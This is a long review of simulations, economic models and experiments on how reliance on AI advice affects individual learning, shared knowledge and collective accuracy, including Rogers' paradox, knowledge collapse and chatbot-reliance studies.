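*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people and one AI. In each round, a person learns alone, copies another person or asks the AI. Learning alone succeeds 66% of the time, or about 63% after a deduction for effort, while copying and asking have no such deduction. At the end of each round, the AI's knowledge becomes the average of the population's. Each round also has a 1% chance of a change in conditions, which makes everyone's knowledge out of date. People with current knowledge have a 93% chance of surviving a round, and others have an 85% chance. Newcomers inherit the survivors' learning habits.

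Collective accuracy is the share of people whose knowledge is current. It is $0.627 \times 0.93 \approx 0.58$ if everyone learns alone, and it is still 0.58 after Collins and colleagues add the AI. It also stays the same when they make learning from other people harder or less reliable, which favours the AI.

In the published equations, the AI is right as often as the population, 58% of the time, while a person who learns alone succeeds 63% of the time. Even the first user would therefore do better without the AI, which makes the result less paradoxical than it sounds. In Rogers' model, by contrast, early copiers benefit from copying.

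*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) simulates 4,000 people and 4,000 facts. Each fact has a 5% chance of changing between one AI model's release and the next. Finding out a fact uses up 0.3 of its value, so people who learn for themselves get 0.7. When an AI model arrives, the average payoff rises, then falls back to 0.7 as fewer people supply fresh information. In the end the AI is right exactly 70% of the time. A study done soon after the release would therefore find a real benefit that later disappears. If AI systems write too much of the training text, there can be no lasting mix of people who ask the AI and people who learn for themselves.

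### What users, developers and regulators can change

Collins and colleagues tested several ways out of the paradox.

| Who could act | Strategy | Effect on collective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Users, interface designers or regulators | Avoid the AI whenever learning alone has a better expected result | None, although people use the AI much less |
| Users, if regulators guarantee the option | See the AI's answer, then learn alone if it is wrong | Higher, but less so in a fast-changing world |
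| Developers | Update the AI more often | Higher up to a point, then little change |
| Developers | Let the AI learn directly from the world | Much higher if it usually succeeds, lower if it often fails and users don't check |

Overriding the AI works better than avoiding it in advance because it gives people a second chance to be right. When the AI is right 58% of the time, someone who chooses the better of two sources, the AI or learning alone, succeeds 63% of the time. Someone who asks the AI first and learns alone after a wrong answer succeeds 84% of the time. The AI then learns from these better-informed people, which raises its own accuracy. By the published formulas, collective accuracy settles at about 89%, or 71% if conditions change every second round on average.

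This assumes that people can tell whether an answer is wrong and lose nothing by checking. If everyone asks the AI first but notices only half of its errors, the same formulas give a collective accuracy of 0.79. If they notice fewer than about 19%, the population does worse than it would without AI. The penalty for checking matters less. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, a check lowers the user's payoff by 0.05, and the population stays well above the baseline if people check and relearn when the answer is wrong. Even with an AI that is right only 70% of the time, a perfect check gives the user a payoff of $1 - 0.05 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.86$.

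An AI that learns for itself, such as by running code or acting in the world, depends less on its users for new knowledge. If it learns reliably and with few resources, the population benefits even if nobody checks its advice. The danger arises when this learning takes few resources but is unreliable, because the AI then often replaces what it learned from people with its own errors.

Choosing a source in advance can help if different sources are good at different things. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) resolve their version of the paradox by using software to direct each learner to a suitable source. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on prices and 50% on regulation, while a colleague is right 60% and 80% of the time. If both subjects are equally common, a learner who chooses a source at random will be right 70% of the time, and one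 who chooses by subject will be right 85% of the time. If the sources are equally accurate on each subject, choosing between them doesn't improve accuracy. Bhatt and colleagues also found in an experiment that people chose badly among several assistants and did better when software chose for them.

Collins and colleagues then added skill loss to the model. Each use of the AI reduces a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth, so that chance halves after about seven uses. If people can copy only the AI, collective accuracy falls, even though they override wrong answers. If they can also learn from other people, with a higher penalty for doing so, they gradually switch to that and accuracy stays high. Phasing out the AI after a while also restores high accuracy. This recovery isn't evidence of path dependence, because removing the AI changes the conditions.

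### Self-limiting reliance can still make people worse off

In Rogers' model people respond to their actual losses, but AI users may not notice all of theirs. If copiers in the first example notice only half of the decline in their payoff, copying seems to be worth $0.9 - 0.25p$. Copying then spreads until 80% of people copy, when it seems no better than learning. At that level copiers actually get 0.5 and the average payoff is 0.54, compared with 0.7 if nobody copied.

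Reliance can do harm even when everyone sees that the AI is getting worse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models collaborators who can do the work themselves, use AI or contribute nothing. The AI's output gets worse as more people use it. For illustration, suppose two partners split everything either produces. Human work produces 1 and subtracts 0.4 from the worker's payoff, while AI-assisted work produces $1 - 0.8x$ and subtracts 0.1, where $x$ is the share of people who use AI.

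AI use then spreads to 75%. The average payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.6 if everyone worked without AI, and it would be highest if about 19% used AI. An AI user gets the full benefit of the effort she saves but bears only half of the loss in her output, and her partner bears the rest. The paper likewise finds that the mixed states have less human work than is best for the population.

### Complements and substitutes

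In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), AI use slows a group's progress without becoming less attractive to individuals. Some people use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result. The AI's effects are fixed in this model, so they don't depend on what its users know.

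In each generation, everyone tries to match the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few do better than the person they imitated, and the next generation learns from them. Progress therefore depends on variety as well as accuracy. Zhong and colleagues draw each person's new skill from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. It has two parameters: $\alpha$, the typical learning error, and $\beta$, the spread of results. On average, a group of $N$ people improves its best skill in each generation by

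$$\beta(0.577 + \ln N) - \alpha.$$

In their main comparison, complement use reduces the learning error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitute use reduces both by 50%. With 1,000 people and the baseline values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the formulas give the following results.

| | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill relative to the previous best | −0.71 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
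| Progress of the best per generation, if everyone does this | 2.74 | 2.76 | 1.37 |

Within the same group, a substitute user is on average 0.17 ahead of a complement user. People copy each other's AI habits according to skill, under the Fermi rule. When anyone can copy anyone, substitution is the only stable state, and it spreads from every mixed start until everyone uses AI as a substitute. Early events therefore don't affect the outcome, and progress is half of what it would be with complement use.

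Zhong and colleagues started some populations with 10% substitute users and others with 10% complement users. The populations with substitute users were ahead at first, but those with complement users overtook them after 18 generations, so an early comparison would make substitution look harmless. The delay probably occurs because people who don't yet use AI still provide variety. If everyone switched at once, the formula implies that complement users would be ahead by the second generation.

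### Who bears the cost of reliance

In Rogers' model, copiers suffer from outdated information but learners don't, so the advantage of learning over copying grows as more people copy. In Zhong and colleagues' model, by contrast, everyone in the group learns from the same best performer. If that person is less skilled because others substituted AI for their own work, everyone loses the same amount, and those who use AI as a substitute keep their lead of 0.17.

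Reliance limits itself in the first example, but it spreads to everyone if learners also lose $0.5p$, perhaps because their work builds on what copiers produce. Learners then get $0.7 - 0.5p$ while copiers still get $0.9 - 0.5p$. Copiers are always 0.2 ahead, so everyone ends up copying and getting 0.4. An analyst who builds on her colleagues' reports shares their losses in this way, whereas one who collects her own sales data is like a learner in Rogers' model, and her work becomes more valuable as her colleagues' figures go out of date.

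Loss of variety can also limit reliance on AI, if work is worth less when it resembles other people's. Frigerio and colleagues derive the crowding in their model from the chance that two people have the same idea. Suppose people working alone choose equally among ten ideas, while an AI suggests one of them half the time and the other nine equally often. Two AI users then have the same idea 28% of the time, compared with 10% for two people working alone or for an AI user and a person working alone. Using AI therefore increases crowding among AI users but not for people who work alone.

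*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), an analysis of 41.3 million natural science papers, offers some evidence that individual benefits and loss of variety can occur together. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't, while science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of topics, especially those with plenty of data. AI use kept spreading despite this narrowing, as in Zhong and colleagues' model. However, productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, and the study measures adoption rather than reliance.

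The advice itself could also depend on history. According to *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), language models may preserve today's norms and biases by reproducing them in text that later models learn from, although the models' effect on cultural diversity is still an open question. Two populations could then rely on AI equally often but hold different beliefs, because their AI systems were first trained on different texts.

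### Testing the case for group selection

Zhong and colleagues propose that competition between groups could stop substitution, because groups of complement users progress faster and people elsewhere may eventually copy their habits. They tested this in a simulation of 1,000 people divided into three groups. One group started without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned skills only within their own group but looked outside it 15% of the time when copying AI habits. Complement use became dominant in this run, while substitution took over in a run without group boundaries.

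The result requires strong boundaries between groups. In 100 runs with different settings, complement use spread and persisted only if more than 90% of this copying took place within groups. With weaker boundaries, it sometimes rose by chance, but substitution later displaced it. A firm would probably struggle to maintain such a boundary if its staff can read online how people elsewhere use AI.

Another problem is that the published settings for the three-group run don't contain the conflict that group selection is supposed to resolve, unless one of the numbers is a misprint. Zhong and colleagues report that both kinds of AI use reduce the learning error by 20%, but that using AI as a complement reduces the spread by 40% and using it as a substitute reduces it by 50%. With equal errors and a wider spread, complement users are more skilled on average, so they make no individual sacrifice.

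In the settings for the 100 runs, complement use reduces the error by 20% and the spread by 50%, while substitute use reduces them by 30% and 75%. With the earlier baseline values, substitute users are ahead by about 0.03 within a group. But a group of 333 people improves by 0.80 per generation if everyone uses AI as a complement, 0.10 if everyone uses it as a substitute, and 2.19 if no one uses it. Competition between groups should therefore favour the group that doesn't use AI.

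This doesn't depend on the baseline values. A group progresses only if $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$ is larger than $\alpha$. If AI reduces the spread ($\beta$) by a larger percentage than the error ($\alpha$), a group that was progressing loses more from the smaller spread than it gains from the smaller error. Complement use has this effect in both sets of group-selection settings, though not in the main comparison. Complement use may still win in the simulations because AI users look more skilled at first, before the groups diverge, and their habits reach the group without AI. Once everyone uses AI, there is nobody left working without it to copy. Zhong and colleagues could test this by letting people occasionally go back to working alone.

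The model also treats people's results as independent, but users of the same AI may get similar suggestions. If 1,000 complement users in the main comparison made only ten independent attempts between them, progress would fall from 2.76 to 0.57 per generation. Zhong and colleagues recommend specialized AI models with varied training data, which would help reduce this overlap. They also acknowledge that AI might let people learn and improve faster. If substitution doubled the number of generations in a given time, the faster pace would almost make up for the lost variety in the main comparison.

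Variety might survive without competition between groups if original work benefits the person who does it. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* models people who gain both from being well informed and from being listened to. In the model, listeners prefer original opinions because these add more to what they already know, which gives people a reason to form their own. A manager could create the same incentive by giving extra weight to demand estimates analysts make before seeing the assistant's figure.

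## Economic models of AI advice and shared knowledge

In Rogers' model, fresh information becomes scarcer as more people copy, which makes learning for oneself more attractive. Scarcity has the opposite effect if people need shared knowledge to use what they learn themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this case. As shared knowledge declines, people benefit less from learning, so they learn less and add even less to shared knowledge. Accurate AI advice can start this decline even though everyone uses the advice sensibly.

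### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

To estimate demand for a product, an analyst needs general knowledge that is useful to every analyst, such as how customers in her industry respond to a recession, and knowledge of her own case, such as why one retailer has just doubled its order. Looking into a puzzling figure teaches her some of both. What she learns about her own case improves today's estimate, while the general lesson mostly helps other people, through reports, conversations or online forums. General knowledge is a public good because everyone can use it at once and the people who add to it get little of the benefit. In the model, one person's contribution is too small to affect her own payoff, so she ignores it.

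Each period, a new cohort of people chooses how much effort $e$ to put into learning. They then receive AI advice about their own cases and combine it with what they have learned. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both the general part and her own case. Her expected payoff is

$$G(X)\,G(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad Y = \sigma^{-2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A.$$

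$X$ is the stock of general knowledge and $Y$ is her knowledge of her own case. Both are precisions, which rise as the likely error of an estimate shrinks. The function $G$ converts precision into the chance of being right, which is 0 at a precision of 0, 68% at 1 and 95% at 4. Her knowledge of her own case comes from what she knows at the start ($\sigma^{-2}$), what she learns ($\lambda_I$ per unit of effort) and the AI's advice ($\tau_A$). The last term reduces the payoff for effort, by an amount that rises more steeply the harder she works.

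She stops learning when a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

$$e^{\alpha-1} = \lambda_I\, G(X)\, g(Y)$$

where $g$ is the slope of $G$. More general knowledge raises the right-hand side, because knowing her own case is worth more when she can interpret it. Better AI advice lowers it, because someone who already knows her case well gains little by studying it further.

Each person in this model gives AI advice the weight it deserves, so nobody refuses it or over-relies on it. The question is how much effort they still put into learning for themselves. "Near-total reliance" means that this effort falls almost to zero.

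### How the stock of knowledge changes

The next cohort inherits

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t}\right]^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn and $\lambda_G$ is what each unit of effort adds to general knowledge. $\Sigma^2$ measures how much the world changes between periods, as new products or diseases make old knowledge less accurate. If $\Sigma^2 = 0.25$ and nobody learns anything, a stock of 4 falls to 2 in the next period, then to 1.33 and then to 1.

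The AI's precision doesn't appear in this equation, so the AI affects the stock only by changing how much people learn. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes the AI's advice as getting worse when general knowledge declines. In the original model, the advice stays just as accurate, but people lose the knowledge they need to use it.

### When knowledge collapses

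A steady state is a stock of general knowledge that stays the same from one period to the next. Zero is always a steady state, because without general knowledge nobody has a reason to learn. Whether a population's knowledge can fall to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%.

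The critical value of the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is 4. When the stock of knowledge $X$ is small, keeping it constant takes new learning proportional to $X^2$. The chance of being right about the general part is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so effort is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, effort shrinks faster than the learning needed to maintain the stock, and the stock falls toward zero, whereas a small stock grows back if $\varepsilon$ is below 4.

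With an elasticity below 4, the population reaches the same positive stock of general knowledge from any starting point above zero, so there is no path dependence. A better AI lowers that stock. With an elasticity above 4, there are two stable states as long as the AI's precision is below a threshold $\tau_A^c$. One has plenty of general knowledge and the other has none, and the starting stock decides which one the population reaches. As the AI becomes more precise, the tipping point between them rises and the stock in the better state falls, until the two meet at $\tau_A^c$. Above the threshold, general knowledge disappears from any starting point.

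The critical elasticity of 4 depends on the form of the model. It doubles to 8 if the general lessons people pass on shrink only with the square root of their effort.

### A numerical case

Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis is purely theoretical, so the parameter values here are only illustrative. The table uses $\varepsilon = 5$ (so $\alpha = 1.2$), $\sigma^{-2} = 1$, $\lambda_I = 4$, $\lambda_G = 1$, $I = 100$ and $\Sigma^2 = 0.25$, and shows the better steady state for four AI precisions. If the chance of being right about the general part is below the tipping point, knowledge is gradually lost.

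| AI precision $\tau_A$ | Right about own case without any effort | Effort compared with no AI | Right about the general part | Tipping point | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 100% | 92% | under 1% | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 76% | 40% | 88% | 5% | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 5% | 72% | 26% | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 83% | 0% | 0% | – | 0 |

The payoff is highest at a precision of about 0.4. Up to that point, people gain more from better advice and saved effort than they lose in general knowledge. Beyond it, the loss outweighs the gain, and at a precision of 0.89 the better state disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, long-run welfare always has a single peak, although for some settings the best precision is zero.

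In this example, the starting stock of knowledge matters much less than the theory might suggest. Without AI, the population recovers from almost any loss of knowledge. A population might plausibly fall below the tipping point only when the AI is close to the threshold.

The speed of the decline also depends on precision. With a precision of 0.9, just past the threshold, the stock takes more than 200 periods to fall to a low level. With a precision of 3, which makes people right about their own cases 95% of the time, effort stops almost at once. The first cohort gets a payoff of 0.88, compared with 0.65 without AI. The next three get 0.77, 0.69 and 0.63, so the fourth cohort is already worse off than people were without AI.

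### Is effort elastic enough?

Kallel and El Louadi object that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured for this purpose. An elasticity of 5 means that if the reward for learning halves, people learn only 1/32 as much. That seems unlikely for doctors or engineers, who also learn because of licensing rules, liability and professional pride. It may be more realistic for people who learn only to finish a task.

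This objection weakens the case for a tipping point, but the harm remains. With an elasticity of 2 and the other settings unchanged, the example has no path dependence. The payoff is 0.71 without AI, and it falls to 0.27 in the long run if an AI makes people right about their own cases 99% of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare goes to zero at either level of elasticity as the AI approaches perfection. To prevent this, some learning has to continue regardless of the reward, and a training requirement might ensure that it does.

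To measure how people respond, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times. Researchers would measure what people contribute publicly, such as documentation or answers in shared forums. Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But some of that discussion may have moved to private chats or company wikis, where it could still add to shared knowledge.

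### Other sources of general knowledge

In the basic model, general knowledge comes only from the learning people do for their own benefit. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's weakest assumption. As an example of knowledge produced by AI, they cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. They add that AI can help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a one-off software fix into reusable documentation.

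Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model also leaves out people whose main purpose is to maintain and pass on knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies spend years providing for and teaching younger relatives. Senior doctors and engineers can play a similar role, and good AI advice doesn't remove their reason for doing so.

Acemoglu and colleagues cover part of this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge every period, so a stock of zero is no longer a steady state. They find that a more precise AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge, and conclude that their main results hold unless AI-made knowledge can fully replace what people produce. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, likewise says that public knowledge will erode unless such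 sources of knowledge are very strong.

Erosion of general knowledge needn't make people worse off, however. In the numerical case, people without AI add about 9.5 units of general knowledge per period. If a 95% accurate AI arrives and nearly everyone stops learning, but another source supplies 3.5% of that amount, people are right about the general part 68% of the time. Their payoff is then 0.65, the same as without AI. If the source supplies 10%, the payoff is 0.75. A small amount is enough here because the first units of general knowledge add the most to the chance of being right. The collapse therefore depends heavily on having almost no other source of general knowledge, which is hard to believe in a field with professional researchers.

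The source must produce true knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check an AI's result, from fields where checking is slow or expensive. In the second kind, models that learn from AI output may mostly repeat their own errors.

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, AI's effect on welfare depends on the task. For work that nobody would do unaided, such as transcribing routine conversations, AI raises welfare even if its output deteriorates as use spreads. For work that people would do anyway, AI always lowers welfare if its output deteriorates enough that some people keep working without it. People who get used to AI for transcription may also use it for journalism, where their use does more damage. Each combination of the model's settings has only one stable outcome, so the loss doesn't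 depend on history.

### Limits on accuracy and support for learning

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could add noise to AI advice to preserve the incentive to learn. If shared knowledge has fallen too far, the regulator would suspend the advice until knowledge recovered, then allow it again up to the precision that maximizes long-run welfare. In the numerical case, that precision limit is about 0.4. The suspension would be necessary only if people were right about the general part less than 5% of the time, so the limit alone would nearly always be enough.

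Such a limit would be very hard to impose. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that countries would have to agree on a measure of accuracy and then monitor it. Users would object too, because a cohort used to 95% accuracy would lose it immediately, while most of the benefit would go to later cohorts. Kallel and El Louadi think limits are more realistic within single professions, some of which already regulate how members give advice.

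Paying people to learn looks better than limiting the AI's accuracy, at least in the numerical case. If 5% of people are paid enough to put in twice the effort that everyone made before AI, together they supply the 10% of the former flow that gives a payoff of 0.75. Their effort lowers the average payoff by less than 0.01, which leaves it well above the 0.68 that people get with the best limit on accuracy, without making the AI worse. However, someone would have to judge which contributions deserve payment. Kallel and El Louadi suggest reputation systems, or free AI access in exchange for data and corrections.

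Better pooling of what people learn (a larger $I$) also always raises welfare in the model, but with strongly diminishing returns. If 10,000 people share their knowledge instead of 100, the accuracy at which collapse begins in the numerical case rises from 83% to 93%. AI itself might do the pooling, but by Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, this would prevent the eventual loss of general knowledge in the numerical case only if pooling improved at least about twelvefold for each unit of AI precision.

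Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, but that replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic. An industry might therefore gain more from a good forum of its own than from one general-purpose assistant that absorbs every firm's lessons.

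### Braess's paradox and the empty forum

People can also lose a forum by leaving it for an AI that later gets worse. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models this case. The paper is named after a traffic result in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey because of how drivers respond.

In each round, a developer decides whether to retrain its AI on fresh data, which costs money. Users then choose between the AI and a human forum, based on how useful each was in the round before. The AI becomes less useful with every round since its last training. The forum becomes less useful as people leave, because fewer are there to answer questions. The share of users who choose the AI is

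$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left(R^{AI}_{t-1} - R^{F}_{t-1}\right)}}$$

where $R^{AI}$ and $R^{F}$ are the benefits of the AI and the forum, and $\beta$ is how strongly users respond to the difference. The developer earns money from usage and chooses when to retrain so as to maximize its profit.

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's first example, a newly trained AI is worth 3 to each user and loses half its value every round. The forum is worth 1 if everybody uses it and nothing if nobody does. Everyone starts with the AI, and $\beta = 1$. If the developer never retrains, the average benefit is 3 in the first round, 1.43 in the second and 0.64 in the third. After the sixth round, users have gained less in total than they would have from the forum alone.

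But this developer would profit most by retraining its AI seven times in 20 rounds, and users would then be better off than without AI. Part of the harm when the AI is neglected also comes from users' erratic choices. With $\beta = 1$, about a third of users would go on choosing an AI that had become worthless.

The paradox appears if users always choose the better option and the benefits stay the same. In the first round, everyone prefers the new AI, and the forum empties. From then on, even a badly outdated AI is better than an empty forum. The developer keeps every user without retraining, so retraining is never profitable. After 20 rounds, each user has gained about 6 from the AI but would have gained 20 from a busy forum, so access to AI has made users worse off. They are locked in because nobody would gain by returning to the forum alone.

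Taitler and Ben-Porat also give an example in which the share of users who start with the AI determines whether people go to the AI or the forum. The AI's value starts at 1.1 and falls by a fifth each round, the forum works well until about 80% of users have left, and $\beta = 10$. Nearly everyone soon uses the forum if at most 70% of users start with the AI, but nearly everyone soon uses the AI if at least 80% start with it.

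The second outcome doesn't last much beyond the ten rounds that Taitler and Ben-Porat plot. By their formula, if the developer still hasn't retrained the AI, its share falls to 81% in round 11, 22% in round 12 and almost nothing in round 13. By then the AI is so poor that enough people try the forum to revive the forum. The starting share therefore affects which service people use for about ten rounds, but not which one they end up using. To keep its users for longer, the developer would have to retrain the AI before they left.

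A regulator could prevent the harm by limiting the time between retrainings. In the example where users always choose the better option, retraining every five rounds gives each user 5.8 per cycle, compared with 5 from the forum. Retraining every six rounds gives each user 5.9, compared with 6 from the forum, so users are slightly worse off. The regulator needs to know how useful the two services are, but not the developer's private data.

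### Whether developers will pay for fresh data

An AI developer that depends on a forum's answers has a reason to keep the forum active. Taitler and Ben-Porat note that Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. They model the forum as passive and leave for future work the case where it sells its data.

Their equations also leave out the AI's dependence on the forum for training data. In the model, retraining restores the AI to full quality however few people still answer questions, so the harm comes entirely from infrequent retraining and an empty forum. If fresh data did depend on an active forum, infrequent retraining would be more dangerous, because a developer that waited too long might find no data worth buying.

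Paying the forum would help if it used the money to attract people who answer questions. But a developer gains nothing from better data if its users have no alternative, so it has no reason to pay when users most need it to. Competition could give it one, since users might leave an outdated AI for a rival's newer one. The model has only one developer, so it probably overstates the danger in a market where several AI companies compete closely.

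### Cheap answers and rare knowledge

Knowledge can also narrow while people keep learning. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, first posted in 2024, simulates people who can either explore the full range of knowledge or use a cheaper AI-assisted process. The AI's answers stay close to common views and leave out rare ones. With the default settings, a 20% discount on the AI process leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's description of the result as a "progressive narrowing" of the information available to people, and adds that a few AI systems could gain influence over which issues the public considers important.

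Peterson recognizes that people, unlike AI models, can choose what to learn from, so they may seek out rare knowledge if they think it is worth the effort. If a full search costs 1 and an AI answer costs 0.8, a person will search whenever she expects the extra information from searching to be worth more than 0.2. As rare knowledge becomes scarcer, it may become more valuable to those who have it, which would limit the narrowing much as scarce information limits copying in Rogers' model.

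This works only if people know roughly what they are missing. An analyst who relies on AI summaries may never come across the obscure trade report that would have changed her estimate. Because she doesn't read such reports, her opinion of them stays low (the hot stove effect). She is also likely to search too little if most of the benefit goes to colleagues who read her work.

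## How much people rely on AI advice in practice

In experiments where people can ask a chatbot for help, they often don't ask, but when they do, they adopt most of the answers they get. In records from one group of real investors, people accepted advice much less often. Whether reliance looks nearly total depends a good deal on which questions researchers choose and which people they count.

### Asking for an answer and adopting it

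Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. A well-known question of this kind is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and otherwise give the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

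In Shaw and Nave's study, participants consulted a chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, their final answer matched its advice 92.7% of the time if the advice was correct and 79.8% if it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% figure overstates reliance as defined earlier, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot were right 45.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for a first answer, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of reliance. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.5%, so about 14 of every 46 people who would have been right ended up wrong. When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%, so about 25 of every 54 people who would have been wrong ended up right.

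These estimates include people who had the chatbot but didn't consult it. By the same figures, those people answered correctly about 45% of the time, nearly the same as participants without a chatbot. So people don't seem to have consulted it mainly on questions they would have got wrong, which makes it possible to estimate reliance for the consulted questions alone.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
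|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 54% | 53% |
| Final answer matched the advice, if consulted | 93% | 80% |
| Estimated reliance, if consulted | 86% | 59% |
| Estimated reliance, all questions | 46% | 31% |

Participants followed the chatbot's wrong advice 59% of the time, but they could not easily tell when it was wrong. Someone who copied every answer would have got about half of the questions right, slightly more than people got right alone. Participants with access to the chatbot averaged about 51%. Relying on it so heavily didn't lower their scores, but it raised them only a little, because they accepted so much wrong advice along with the correct advice.

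Reliance also varies between people, which the averages don't show. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one question, and 35% of them used it once or never. Among those who used it at least twice and had no time limit, accuracy was 80% when the chatbot was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The lighter users were about as accurate as people without a chatbot, whether the chatbot was correct or wrong. A population like this one is some way from near-total reliance, although a researcher who looked only at the heavier users might think it was close.

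A deadline did not make people rely on the chatbot more. With 30 seconds per question, participants consulted it on 50% of questions, compared with 54% without a limit. They also followed its advice somewhat less often when it was correct. Asking a chatbot takes time, so a longer deadline, such as an afternoon, might have a different effect. Under the time limit, heavier users benefited even from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, averaging about 42% correct, compared with 33% for people without the chatbot.

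### Whether rewards make people more sceptical

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid about half of the 450 participants \$0.20 for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and its advice was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but don't eliminate it.

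Their accuracy figures suggest that much of this improvement had little to do with scepticism. Without the chatbot, the rewarded participants were right 64.2% of the time and the others 42.4%. Wrong advice reduced those figures to 45.5% and 30.7%, a relative drop of somewhat under 30% in both groups. The rewarded participants may have rejected more wrong advice mainly because more of them had worked out the answer. The comparison is rough, since each person answered only one question without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also varied payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

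Rewards also changed how much reliance was sensible. A chatbot that was right half the time was slightly more accurate than unpaid participants but clearly less accurate than rewarded ones. Rewarded participants with access to it got 63.3% right, about the same as without it.

People varied widely in how much they relied on AI advice. In the first experiment, a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. People who trusted AI more also consulted it more, so measuring reliance only among people who choose to use a chatbot will tend to overestimate it for everyone else.

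The choice of questions also affects how much people rely on AI advice, because a wrong answer that people already find tempting is probably easier to accept than one that looks strange. The analyst would presumably notice the error if her assistant predicted that demand for umbrellas would triple in a drought.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer, a choice Shaw and Nave did not measure. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, got nearly all the questions wrong. People with access to the AI could ask for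 its answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the fifth.

In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions they declined and the share they answered correctly.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
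|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost stopped declining to answer once an AI answer was available, and it made little difference whether they had asked for it. When they had to ask, they did so on about nine questions in ten without payment, far more often than in Shaw and Nave's experiments. This may be because thinking harder doesn't help with questions such as the colour of a uniform.

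Wrong AI advice replaced correct answers as well as supplying answers to people who had none. Without payment, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments that measured it, so wrong advice replaced about two thirds of the correct answers people would have given alone. With payment, it replaced between 40% and 50%. Participants who could earn or lose money also asked for advice less often. Payment did not improve unaided answers in two of the three experiments, so here it probably made people more sceptical, unlike in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

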